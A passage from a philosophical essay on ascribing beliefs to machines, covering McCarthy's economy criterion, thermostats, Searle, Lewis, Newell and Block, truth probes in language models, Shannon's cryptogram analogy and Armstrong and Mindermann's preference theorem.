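| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
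| Along the walls, turning whenever one is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as likely as the device description. For the random path, the device description has a probability of only 92%.

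For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent's score was 92.14, and the device description would have done better. An observer who allows for switching incurs only a small penalty when the agent never switches.

The experiment is a modest test of the method. The researchers chose the paths themselves, so the results show that the method agrees with our intuitions about these paths, but not that it can detect agents. The results also depend on the list of possible goals. The path along the walls might suggest that the triangle wants to avoid them, but no agent description had that goal. Because the agents know the whole map, the test compares ways of ascribing goals more than ways of ascribing beliefs. In the general version of the method, an agent can be uncertain about its environment.

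McGregor and colleagues point out, more generally, that every deterministic policy is the only best one for some combination of environment and goal, so no particular kind of behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems. An observer who allowed all these combinations would need a prior that made the contrived ones unlikely. In the grid, the short list of goals excluded them.

The method departs from McCarthy's wording by comparing ascriptions of belief with a physical description. The physical description's length counts against it, so it isn't automatically preferred. A stone that falls or warms in the sun has behavior to account for, but it gets no beliefs because physics describes that behavior better.

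### Thermostats, cars and light switches

McCarthy accepts that we don't need beliefs to study thermostats, but says ascribing them is legitimate. These positions are consistent because an ascription can express correct information about a machine even when there are other ways to express it. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn the owner not to put the control on a radiator, where it will "think" the whole room is hot, lower the blanket's temperature and make the bed too cold. He comments that most people could understand the control without the word "think", but that the manufacturer was probably right to expect the word to help some users.

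McCarthy also insists that a thermostat has only three beliefs and that it doesn't, for example, believe that it is a thermostat. Dennett allows it about half a dozen, including beliefs about whether the boiler is on. The economy criterion favours McCarthy's shorter list if the extra beliefs explain nothing further.

But Dennett goes on to doubt that a simple thermostat has beliefs about a room or a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to different parts, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagines giving the thermostat an eye for spotting people who shiver, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would reduce the number of other jobs it could do and make it clearer that its beliefs were about the temperature of the room.

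McCarthy's account can accommodate the water tank, because his second-order predicate β(W, M, B) depends on the world W as well as the machine M. If someone connects the thermostat to a tank, its world changes, and a predicate that ascribes beliefs about water becomes a better one.

For Dennett, added complexity makes a system's beliefs more specific. McCarthy denies that complexity is the main factor in whether a system has beliefs at all. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he gives the car as a counterexample and thinks a computer's basic hardware, considered apart from its program, may be another. In 1983 he adds that he doesn't support the common habit of attributing personalities to cars and boats.

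He doesn't explain why cars are a hard case, but it's probably because beliefs add so little to an explanation of what cars do. A car turns left when the driver turns the wheel left. We could say the car believes the driver wants to go left, but this belief would change exactly as the position of the wheel does, and the wheel is easier to observe. Adding thousands of parts to the engine wouldn't make the belief more useful. Cruise control is different, because it compares the car's speed with a setting and adjusts the engine. The belief that the car is too slow explains what cruise control does in the same way that the belief that the room is too cold explains what a thermostat does.

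A computer's hardware runs whatever program it is given. Beliefs about chess might explain what the hardware does while it runs a chess program, but they would be useless once it ran a payroll program. It makes more sense to ascribe these beliefs to the chess program.

### Searle's objection

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program can't be enough to understand anything. He imagines being locked in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following English rules for manipulating the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

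In the same paper, Searle says people speak metaphorically when they say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an automatic door knows when to open. We describe tools as though they had purposes and knowledge because they serve our purposes. Such descriptions don't show that the tools have either, and Searle holds that his car and his adding machine understand nothing. He also objects to McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs. He argues that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false.

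Searle later called McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggeration about computers. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy named the same three beliefs as in his 1979 paper.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replies that Searle has misunderstood him. He doesn't think that all machines have beliefs, and he mentions telephones, light switches and calculators as examples of machines that don't. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when someone's knowledge about it "can best be expressed" that way, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child can understand this from what he already knows about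 beliefs.

The economy formula alone wouldn't rule out a belief for the light switch. An observer could say that when the switch is up, it believes that somebody wants light, and that its goal is to give people what they want. This explains why the lamp is on, and the empty ascription doesn't. To rule out the belief, McCarthy has to say that "The switch is up" better expresses what we know. His reply to Searle therefore relies on the same comparison with a physical description that we needed for the warm stone.

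McCarthy also compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only ever counted no objects or one, but we still include 0 and 1. Similarly, we wouldn't need the concept of belief if there were only thermostats, but a theory of belief has to cover simple cases too. This explains why a theorist might want to include thermostats, but Searle needn't accept the comparison. Zero belongs with the other numbers because it obeys nearly all the same rules. A thermostat doesn't reason from its beliefs or infer new ones, so its beliefs resemble ours much less closely.

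Even if Searle is right that a thermostat's beliefs are metaphorical, the economy criterion is still useful for choosing among metaphors. The disagreement is about whether a good ascription means the thermostat really has beliefs.

Dennett thinks it is pointless to try to separate real believers from systems that are merely handy to treat as believers. For him, any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a believer is a believer in the fullest sense. McGregor and colleagues leave open whether there is a difference. They think it is worth explaining how a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, even if the sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

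McCarthy considers an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person. Searle could object that ascribing a belief to a thermostat expresses much less. If a man believes that the room is too cold, we expect him to put on a sweater or complain, and to be surprised if a thermometer reads 30 degrees. We expect only one message from a thermostat. McCarthy has an answer in his example of a dog that wants to go out. Saying this about the dog is informative because it corresponds to what we say about people, but it doesn't commit us to saying that the dog knows that it is a dog or that it wants to go out.

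The reply to Searle also makes the thermostat's beliefs depend on who is describing it. For a child, ascribing beliefs may be the best way to express what he knows about the thermostat, while an engineer with a wiring diagram may have no need to ascribe any. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He argues that we are free to ascribe beliefs or not, but that the success of the resulting predictions is an objective fact. An engineer who never mentions the thermostat's beliefs could still check whether the child's predictions come true.

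## Belief predicates for families of machines

At the end of his economy criterion, McCarthy prefers a belief predicate that applies to a family of machines over one that applies to a single machine. He doesn't explain why or say which machines make up a family.

A family predicate is a compromise between two extremes in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the ad hoc table for a single machine and the universal definition that McCarthy thought impossible. It covers the machines in some group F. We can write it as

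B_F(M, s, p) ↔ B*(m_c(s), p),

where c is the construction of machine M. The mapping m_c translates the physical states of machines built that way into a set of common states, and B* gives the beliefs that go with each common state. The whole family shares B*, but each construction needs its own mapping.

McCarthy's preference for belief predicates that apply to many machines makes sense only if the machines share a belief structure. An observer could combine a thermostat's table with a chess program's by adding the rule "Use the first table for thermostats and the second for chess programs". The combined predicate would cover more machines than either table, but it would be no better, because it would add no information about any of them.

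### A thousand thermostats

Suppose a housing company owns 1,000 thermostats of three constructions:

| Construction | Number | "The room is too cold" | "The room is OK" | "The room is too hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal strip | 500 | Strip bent left | Strip nearly straight | Strip bent right |
| Gas-filled bellows | 300 | Bellows contracted | Bellows half expanded | Bellows fully expanded |
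| Electronic sensor | 200 | Memory holds 1 | Memory holds 2 | Memory holds 3 |

The observer needs one belief structure and three mappings for these thermostats. If the company buys a fourth kind, the observer only has to add a mapping. The belief structure stays the same, which is the constancy McCarthy saw in the beliefs of thermostats as a class.

Description length shows how much the observer saves. Suppose the beliefs, goal and rule of choice take 40 bits to state, and each mapping takes 20. A physical description of one construction, with no mention of beliefs, takes 50 bits. (The observer also has to record which construction each thermostat has, but this costs the same either way.)

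| Constructions | Shared beliefs and mappings | Physical descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 bits | 50 bits |
| 2 | 80 bits | 100 bits |
| 3 | 100 bits | 150 bits |
| 10 | 240 bits | 500 bits |

With these figures, the physical description is shorter if all the thermostats have the same construction, even if the company owns a million of them. Ascribing beliefs gives a shorter description once there are two constructions.

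A predicate for one machine is also easy to fit artificially to the observations. Suppose an observer watches one thermostat for a week. The house cools overnight, and the heat comes on at seven each morning. He could ascribe to the thermostat the belief "It is morning" and the goal of heating the house in the morning. This accounts for everything he has seen, with no more beliefs than an ordinary ascription. But a thermostat of the same construction in a shady flat comes on at three in the afternoon, and one in a bakery rarely comes on. A single predicate for all three has to ascribe beliefs about the temperature.

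The observer could discover his mistake from the first thermostat alone, because it would also call for heat on a cold evening, but he might have to wait months for one. The other thermostats give him evidence about what the first would do in states it hasn't yet entered.

For the same reason, a family predicate supports predictions about machines that nobody has tested. After checking ten thermostats of each construction, the observer can expect the other 970 to call for heat when they believe the room is too cold. The prediction also covers thermostats that nobody has built yet, so no finite number of simulations could establish it.

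### A setting that never moves

The preference for fewer beliefs can conflict with the preference for predicates that cover a family of machines. Suppose a landlord has glued the dial of one thermostat at 20 degrees. The setting-and-reading predicate ascribes to this thermostat the belief "The temperature should be 20 degrees" in every state it can enter. An observer who considers only this thermostat can drop the belief and put the number into the rule of choice: "If the temperature is 19 degrees or less, call for heat." The smaller predicate accounts for the same messages and state changes, so McCarthy's formula favours it.

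Suppose one of 1,000 thermostats has its dial glued in place, while people can still turn the dials on the other 999. The glued thermostat and its neighbour both read 20 degrees, but the neighbour's dial is set to 22, so only the neighbour calls for heat. Their different beliefs about what the temperature should be explain this, so a belief predicate for the whole family still ascribes such a belief to all 1,000.

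McCarthy doesn't say which preference should take priority. Applying his formula only to predicates that cover the whole family would not avoid the conflict, because the observer could still remove the belief from only the glued thermostat. The new predicate would cover the same family with fewer beliefs and, given a special rule of choice for the glued thermostat, would account for just as much.

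To prevent this, we have to require the same rule of choice for every member, such as "Call for heat if the temperature is at least a degree below what it should be". The observer can't apply this rule to the glued thermostat without ascribing a belief about what the temperature should be. Minimizing description length leads to the same result. A special rule for one thermostat takes extra bits to state and saves none, because the rule has to include the 20 degrees anyway.

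McCarthy has good reason to keep the belief, because it distinguishes one machine from another. A tenant who asks why his flat is colder than his neighbour's needs this information.

### Broken thermostats and mad pain

McCarthy credits a thermostat with knowing whether the room is too cold even after its wires are cut, which raises the question of which machines belong to a family. Considered alone, this thermostat is much like a stone that warms in the sun, because its state changes with the temperature but it no longer controls anything. McCarthy's "excuse" for ascribing the knowledge is that our language lets us distinguish a broken temperature control system from a certain collection of parts. Both descriptions fit the same parts, but only the first places them in the family of thermostats, where a strip bent left corresponds to the belief that the room is too cold.

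The philosopher David Lewis defended this move more generally in his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". He imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no wish to stop the pain. He also imagined a Martian who behaves in pain just as we do, but whose pain consists of fluid filling cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, so he proposed that a state counts as pain if, with few exceptions, it has the usual causes and effects of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that plays this role in other people, and the Martian is in the state that plays it in Martians.

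Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the idea to beliefs and desires. He compares an unusual person to a defective pocket calculator, a Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In the defective one, the same state has different effects, so nobody who examined only that calculator would interpret the state that way. Lewis holds that the defective calculator still has the number in register 17, because that is the best interpretation of the state for 58Cs in general.

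He therefore looks for a scheme that assigns beliefs to every member of a kind as a function of its physical state. The best scheme does best over all members and times, even if it does badly for a few exceptional members. This is close to McCarthy's family predicate. The thermostat with cut wires has the beliefs that any other thermostat of its construction would have with its strip in the same position.

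The beliefs we ascribe can depend on which population we choose. Suppose the factory installed ten of the 500 metal strips backwards. In those ten thermostats, the strip bends left when the room is hot, so the thermostat calls for more heat. If the population is all 500, the ten wrongly believe that the room is too cold. If the population is just the ten, we could say that they correctly believe the room is hot and want to make it hotter.

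Lewis prefers a population that includes the individual, in which the individual isn't exceptional, and that forms a natural kind, such as a species. (Lewis also prefers that the population be us, but that doesn't help with thermostats.) These considerations conflict for the ten thermostats, since all 500 make a more natural group but the ten are exceptional in it. McCarthy's interest in repair is a reason to choose the larger group, because a repairer who ascribes the false belief will look at the part that measures the temperature. Lewis accepts that sometimes nothing settles the choice, and that what the individual believes is then indeterminate.

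An obvious objection is that a thermostat's beliefs shouldn't depend on what other thermostats do. Lewis takes this seriously, at least for people, whose mental states seem intrinsic to them. But he also wants to allow for exceptional cases like the madman, and he sees no way to fully respect both intuitions. He compromises by saying that the state is inside the individual, but which belief it is depends partly on others of the same kind.

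He also includes in the population members that might have existed. Elliott gives a reason for this in *Of Mice and Madmen*. If an evil scientist cloned one bizarre person a dozen times on a remote island, the clones might outnumber the normal people who have some rare mental state, but nobody else's mental states should change as a result. Similarly, an ordinary thermostat shouldn't lose its beliefs because the factory later makes 10,000 thermostats with the strips reversed.

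Elliott argues that such large populations create a problem. He illustrates it with six mice, each with five neurons of types a and b. Three mice have mostly a-type neurons and behave one way, while the other three have mostly b-type neurons and behave another way. The first three clearly seem to be in one mental state and the rest in another. However, if we allow each state one exception, we can swap any mouse from the first group with any mouse from the second, and the new groups fit just as well. Every mouse is therefore in the first state under one fitting scheme and in the second under another. In a population of billions, swapping two individuals makes even less difference to what is typical.

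Elliott considers two solutions and argues against the first, which is to prefer the scheme with the fewest exceptions. In McCarthy's case, this preference might mean denying beliefs to the thermostat with cut wires, because it is an exception to the rule that a thermostat turns on the heat when it believes the room is too cold. The second solution is to prefer schemes that group individuals more naturally, though Elliott finds difficulties there too. Description length is one way to measure how natural a grouping is. The obvious group can be described briefly as "mostly a-type neurons", while a description of a swapped group has to list its exceptions.

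### The knowledge level

The thermostats' predicate lists a mapping for each known construction. A predicate can cover a wider family if the observer doesn't need to know how its members work. In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, proposes a way to describe systems without that knowledge. Engineers already describe the same computer at several levels, such as circuits, logical elements and programs, and Newell adds a level above programs.

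At Newell's knowledge level, a system is an agent with knowledge, goals and possible actions. One law, which he calls the principle of rationality, connects them. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this law yields its behaviour. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's internal structure, so two agents can have the same knowledge even if they share no parts.

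Philosophers call this multiple realisation. McCarthy's own example is robots made of cells in the Game of Life. Large squares of Life cells can act as the single cells of any other cellular automaton, so there are infinitely many ways to build a robot there. A robot that knew the rule of the game but nothing about the world's initial state couldn't work out the psychology of its fellow robots, because the rule doesn't determine how they are built. This also suggests why an observer can't reach a universal definition of belief by adding constructions to a family predicate one at a time, since the list would never end.

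Predicates for wide families have practical uses. McCarthy points out that a trip-planning program has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and to airline reservation computers. If it can ascribe "knows which flights are full" to both, it can plan to ask either. The better the program is at interpreting the answers, the less it needs to know about how the agent or computer stores the information.

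The disadvantage is that knowledge and goals often don't determine what an agent will do. Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story of a princess whose lover must open one of two doors. She knows that a tiger is behind one and a rival behind the other, and she signals which to open. The story doesn't reveal her choice, and a complete list of her knowledge and goals wouldn't either. Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete. McCarthy likewise says that ascribing mental structure to people always gives a highly incomplete system, whereas a programmer can predict a program's results without thinking about circuits.

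This causes a second conflict within the economy criterion. Suppose one of the 1,000 thermostats always waits a minute before calling for heat. An ad hoc predicate could explain the delay by ascribing a belief such as "The room has only just become too cold". The family predicate ascribes no such belief, so it explains less of this thermostat's behaviour. McCarthy's formula therefore doesn't favour the family predicate, and it doesn't take into account that this predicate also covers the other 999 thermostats.

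### Block's look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that tests whether behaviour alone can determine which systems belong to a family. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. For an hour it talks as sensibly as a person, but Block denies that it has any intelligence, because its programmers did all the thinking.

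At the knowledge level, this machine can be described in the same way as an ordinary speaker. Suppose the judge mentions that the bank closes at five, then asks whether he can cash a cheque there at six. The machine answers no, and an observer could have predicted this by ascribing to the machine the belief that the bank closes at five.

Newell's account contains a partial reply. He argues that a complete table of an agent's knowledge would be infinite. Even for a single chess position, there is no limit to the questions that could affect a player's choice, such as whether the queen can take a pawn if a certain bishop moves. A finite agent therefore has to generate its knowledge as it needs it. Block avoids this argument by limiting the conversation to an hour, but his table is still enormous. If the judge chose from only 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would need about 10^60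 replies, or roughly ten billion for every atom in the Earth. Nobody will ever have to explain the behavior of such a machine. But Block only needs it to be possible, because he is arguing about what intelligence is.

Look-up tables are practical for simpler tasks. A table with a move for each position can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and so can a program that looks for lines with two marks. Suppose each has a fault and never blocks one of the diagonals. An observer could say that both believe this diagonal doesn't count, and could beat either of them by using it. A programmer might repair the program by correcting one line of code, but would have to correct the table at every position where the diagonal matters. Ascribing the belief is therefore equally useful for predicting both machines, but more useful for repairing the program. McCarthy ascribes beliefs for both purposes, so an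 observer might reasonably use one family of machines for prediction and a narrower one for repair.

McCarthy can exclude Block's talking machine from a narrower family because his predicates refer to a machine's states. For a thermostat, one line is enough to specify which states go with which beliefs. The states of Block's machine are places in a table. The places at which it "believes" that the bank closes at five may have nothing in common except the conversations that lead to them. An observer would have to read and interpret those conversations himself to identify the places.

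### What counts as the believer in a language model

With a thermostat, it is clear which object has the beliefs. With a language model there are at least four candidates, and each suits different beliefs:

| Believer | A belief that suits it |
|---|---|
| The weights | "Paris is in France" |
| One conversation | "The user's name is Maria" |
| The character the model is playing | "Moriarty planned the robbery" |
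| A line of models | "Paris is in France", in one version after another |

As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Some products now keep notes about a user, but they add these to the new conversation as text. If the weights were the whole machine, it would have only one state and could never learn Maria's name. The observer can avoid this conclusion by treating the weights as the machine's construction and the text so far as what determines its state.

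A thousand simultaneous conversations with one model are like a thousand thermostats of the same construction with different settings. The model may believe in one conversation that the user is called Maria and in another that the user is called Ahmed. These beliefs would be inconsistent in a single believer, but no information passes between the two conversations. Both beliefs follow from one rule, that the model in each conversation believes the user has whatever name the user gave.

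The model's belief that Paris is in France is more like the glued dial. In a conversation about cooking rice, the belief explains nothing and never changes, so an observer who considers only that conversation would drop it. He needs it to explain why the model answers correctly in other conversations, or why the model does better than one whose training data left out geography.

Characters do not follow this division. If a model playing Sherlock Holmes says that Moriarty planned the robbery, then under criterion 2.5 this is one of the model's beliefs unless the observer ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. The observer can avoid both conclusions by ascribing the belief to Holmes. Two models from different companies might then share more beliefs while both play Holmes than one model keeps when it switches from Holmes to Watson. A character can therefore work like a family predicate,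 with one belief structure that each model implements differently.

McCarthy's preference for families favours the widest unit only for beliefs that its members share, so we don't have to choose one of the four units for every purpose. The belief about Maria's name belongs to one conversation because no wider unit shares it. The observer can try ascribing "Paris is in France" to a whole line of models, but he has to check that each new version still gives that answer.

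### Probes for truth across topics

An observer could work out from a conversation what a sensible speaker would believe at that point, but this method would work equally well for Block's machine. To find out whether a language model has states that correspond to beliefs, the observer has to look at its activations. Researchers do this with truth probes, such as the one Lampinen and colleagues fitted to Gemma's activations. These probes are classifiers that receive only the activations, not the text.

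Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling a model's internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate where we expect the model to know the answer, it should be coherent, and the model should use it to produce its output. It should also be uniform, meaning that the same representation, decoded in the same way, should work for every topic, including the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Reversing the probe's direction for some topic counts as decoding it differently. Uniformity is a family requirement within one machine, since it requires one mapping for all topics instead of an ad hoc mapping for each.

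Early probes failed the simple test of negation. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were impressively accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the result depends on which layer one probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes at each layer and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10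 scored about 0, so they almost always rated false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both the simple facts and their negations.

A score of 0 is very different from guessing, since reversing the probe's answers would make nearly all of them correct. The early layers may represent whether "Paris" and "France" belong together. A probe that detects this would give the same answer for "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false, so it would be right about one and wrong about the other.

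Statements comparing numbers cause similar trouble. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes for truth transfer between datasets, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with those of a decoder given only the wording of each sentence. Both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller. The wording decoder got every answer wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers tend to come first in true sentences. The probe for Llama 2 13B, with 13 billion parameters, was right only 7% of the time, so it had probably learned something similar. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version was right 55% of the time, far better than the wording decoder but barely better than guessing.

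*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. The difference between the two Llama models is consistent with this, but two models are too few to establish it.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on different tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, then compared the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. Probes with more similar directions transferred better between tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. The paper concludes that each task has its own geometry of truth.

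The low similarities alone don't justify this conclusion. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so two probes with a similarity of 0.4 have a good deal in common. The failures of transfer are better evidence. An observer of these models would need several mappings from activations to beliefs, and would have to know the topic to choose one.

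### Carrying a probe to another model

A probe for one model doesn't work directly on another, because their activations may have different numbers of dimensions and arrange information differently. The observer first has to translate between the two sets of activations, just as he needs different mappings for a metal strip and an electronic sensor.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) did this within single lines of models. It transferred probes for eight classification tasks from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, and a direction that changes the language of a model's answers between two sizes of Gemma 2. Similar experiments could test whether a line of models shares a belief predicate, though these ones did not study truth.

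Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three different companies. They fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models, using ordinary text with no labels for truth. To use Llama's probe on Gemma, for example, they in effect translated Gemma's activations into Llama's and then applied the probe. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. If Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of 0.80, a transferred probe would score between about 0.74 and 0.77.

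Truthfulness probes may therefore transfer more easily between models than between topics. But Sadeghi and Becker trained and tested their probes on different parts of the same set of questions, so they didn't test both kinds of transfer at once. Three models could all have a direction that tracks truth on these questions but fails on negated statements.

They also tested steering, in which one adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output. This is relevant to Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation. The steering directions lost more of their effect than the probes lost of their performance in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the standards the researchers had set in advance. Within each model, the best direction for detecting truth was also not the best for changing the output. An observer who finds a probe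 that works across several models still has to show that what the probe detects affects the models' behavior.

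## Whether economy picks out a single ascription

McCarthy left his criteria vague, and he accepted that this would be a serious fault if widely different ascriptions could satisfy them equally well. He thought this was unlikely for systems of practical interest. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he argued that if radically different ascriptions were often equally good, we would notice ambiguities we couldn't resolve in our everyday talk about our acquaintances' beliefs.

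McCarthy also considers a program that stores sentences in its memory, draws inferences from them and does what it concludes will advance its goals. Anyone who knows how it works would say that it believes the stored sentences, so a failure of his criteria would be easy to recognise. He admits that it would be embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs satisfied the criteria equally well.

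### What all good predicates agree on

Under McCarthy's test for individual beliefs, a system believes p in state s if every reasonably good belief predicate ascribes p to it in that state, so the test doesn't need a single best predicate. The result depends on how good a predicate must be to count as reasonably good. If the empty predicate qualified, no system would have any beliefs under the test, because that predicate ascribes none. The empty predicate is perfectly consistent, stable and economical, so it would do well if the observer averaged its scores on the seven criteria. The observer therefore has to require every good predicate to account for behaviour.

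The test also depends on wording. The three-sentence predicate for a thermostat shares no sentence with the one about its setting and reading, so if both are good, the thermostat believes nothing by this test. If each predicate also includes the obvious consequences of its sentences, both ascribe "The room is too cold" in a cold room, and the thermostat then believes it. Whether it has a belief about the exact temperature remains open.

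### How long a cryptogram has to be

McCarthy expects good belief predicates to be rare for the same reason that a cryptogram rarely has two solutions. A solver guesses a cipher that would produce the cryptogram from a plausible message. He never proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find a second one unless the cryptogram is very short. The criteria for a good predicate correspond to the general idea of a cipher, and a particular belief predicate corresponds to a particular cipher.

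Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in 1949 why the length of a coded message affects whether it has a single solution. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout. The key is one of about 4 × 10^26 possible pairings, so specifying it takes about 88 bits. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because spelling, grammar and sense rule out most sequences. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy, which the solver uses to eliminate keys. Since 88 ÷ 3.2 is 27.5, about 28 letters of the coded message are enough to identify the key.

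With n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is roughly 2^(88 − 3.2n):

| Letters | Wrong keys that still fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70 million billion |
| 20 | 17 million |
| 28 | 0.3 |
| 40 | One in a trillion |

(This counts keys as different even if they differ only in letters that the message doesn't use.)

In ascribing beliefs, the behaviour corresponds to the cryptogram, and there is redundancy because most combinations of beliefs, goals and actions don't make sense. A man who wants bread, believes that the shop is shut and sets off for the shop makes as little sense as a word without vowels. McCarthy's first six criteria describe which combinations make sense. Without such restrictions there would be no redundancy, and an observer could watch a machine forever without ruling out any ascription.

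Even a long cryptogram is impossible to solve if it was encrypted with a one-time pad. The pad uses a new random key for each letter, so the whole key is as long as the message, and Shannon proved that the cryptogram then reveals nothing about the message except its length. Similarly, if an observer ascribes a new belief or goal for every action, the actions can't show which ascription is right. The economy criterion helps because preferring few, stable beliefs limits how much the observer has to infer, just as a short key limits what a codebreaker has to find.

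A longer message doesn't help if the message is symmetrical. Suppose someone records a series of coin tosses as H and T and may or may not have swapped the two letters. A million tosses wouldn't show whether he had, because the swapped record is just as plausible as the original and both keys are equally short. McCarthy's analogy therefore supports his claim only if beliefs are more like English than like coin tosses.

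### Trading beliefs against goals

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. We would normally say that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. But we could say that she believes it will be sunny and wants to get wet. Neither pair includes the other, so McCarthy's formula doesn't rank them.

Wanting to get wet is a poor reason to take an umbrella. But if she expects sunshine, the umbrella is unlikely to keep her dry when she would rather be wet, and she might like the shade. We can make this precise by supposing that she does whatever has the best average result. The table shows how much better or worse off she would be with the umbrella than without it:

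| What she expects and wants | Chance of rain | Umbrella's value in rain | Its value in sunshine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rain, wants to stay dry | 80% | 5 | −1 | 3.8 |
| Expects sunshine, wants to get wet, likes shade | 20% | −1 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Expects sunshine, hates getting wet | 20% | 20 | −0.25 | 3.8 |

The woman who hates getting wet is the most troublesome case because nothing about her is odd. Her choice depends only on each probability multiplied by its corresponding value, so an observer can always lower one and raise the other without changing the predicted choice.

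He can learn more by watching her for longer. If she takes the umbrella only when rain is forecast, an observer who thinks she wants to get wet has to say that she believes the opposite of every forecast, which criterion 2.2 counts against. If she also says it's going to rain, he has to ascribe a goal that involves lying, which falls under criterion 2.5. To find out whether she expects rain or merely hates getting wet, he could offer her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it doesn't. If she chooses the first, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this assumes that £10 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, which is again an assumption about what she wants.

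An observer can make a similar swap for a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18:

| | Usual ascription | Swapped ascription |
|---|---|---|
| From the dial | "The temperature should be 20 degrees" | "The temperature is 20 degrees" |
| From the thermometer | "The temperature is 18 degrees" | "The temperature should be 18 degrees" |
| In every state | "Heating warms the room" | "Heating cools the room" |

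Under the swapped ascription, the thermostat thinks the room is two degrees too warm and calls for heat to cool it. This fits everything the thermostat does at any temperature and setting. Each ascription has three sentences, one of which changes as the room warms up, and both take about the same number of bits to write down. Inclusion, counting, stability and description length therefore don't favor either ascription.

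### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

A theorem about preferences shows that ties like this also arise for things other than thermostats. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether we can infer what people want from what they do, without assuming that they are rational.

They describe a person by a policy, π, which gives the action he takes in each situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, according to how much he wants it. A planner, P, which contains all his skill, biases and errors, turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with his policy if P(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy from the start, which is like having a cryptogram of unlimited length.

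Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and find three absurd pairs that do very well:

- (P_π, 0). The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner P_π produces π regardless. The person wants nothing and acts as he does anyway.
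- (P_g, R_π). The reward R_π is 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The "greedy" planner P_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants to do exactly what he does.
- (−P_g, −R_π). The rewards are reversed, and the planner picks the lowest. The person hates everything he does and always does what he hates most.

The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function yields π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair, where c is the length of these instructions.

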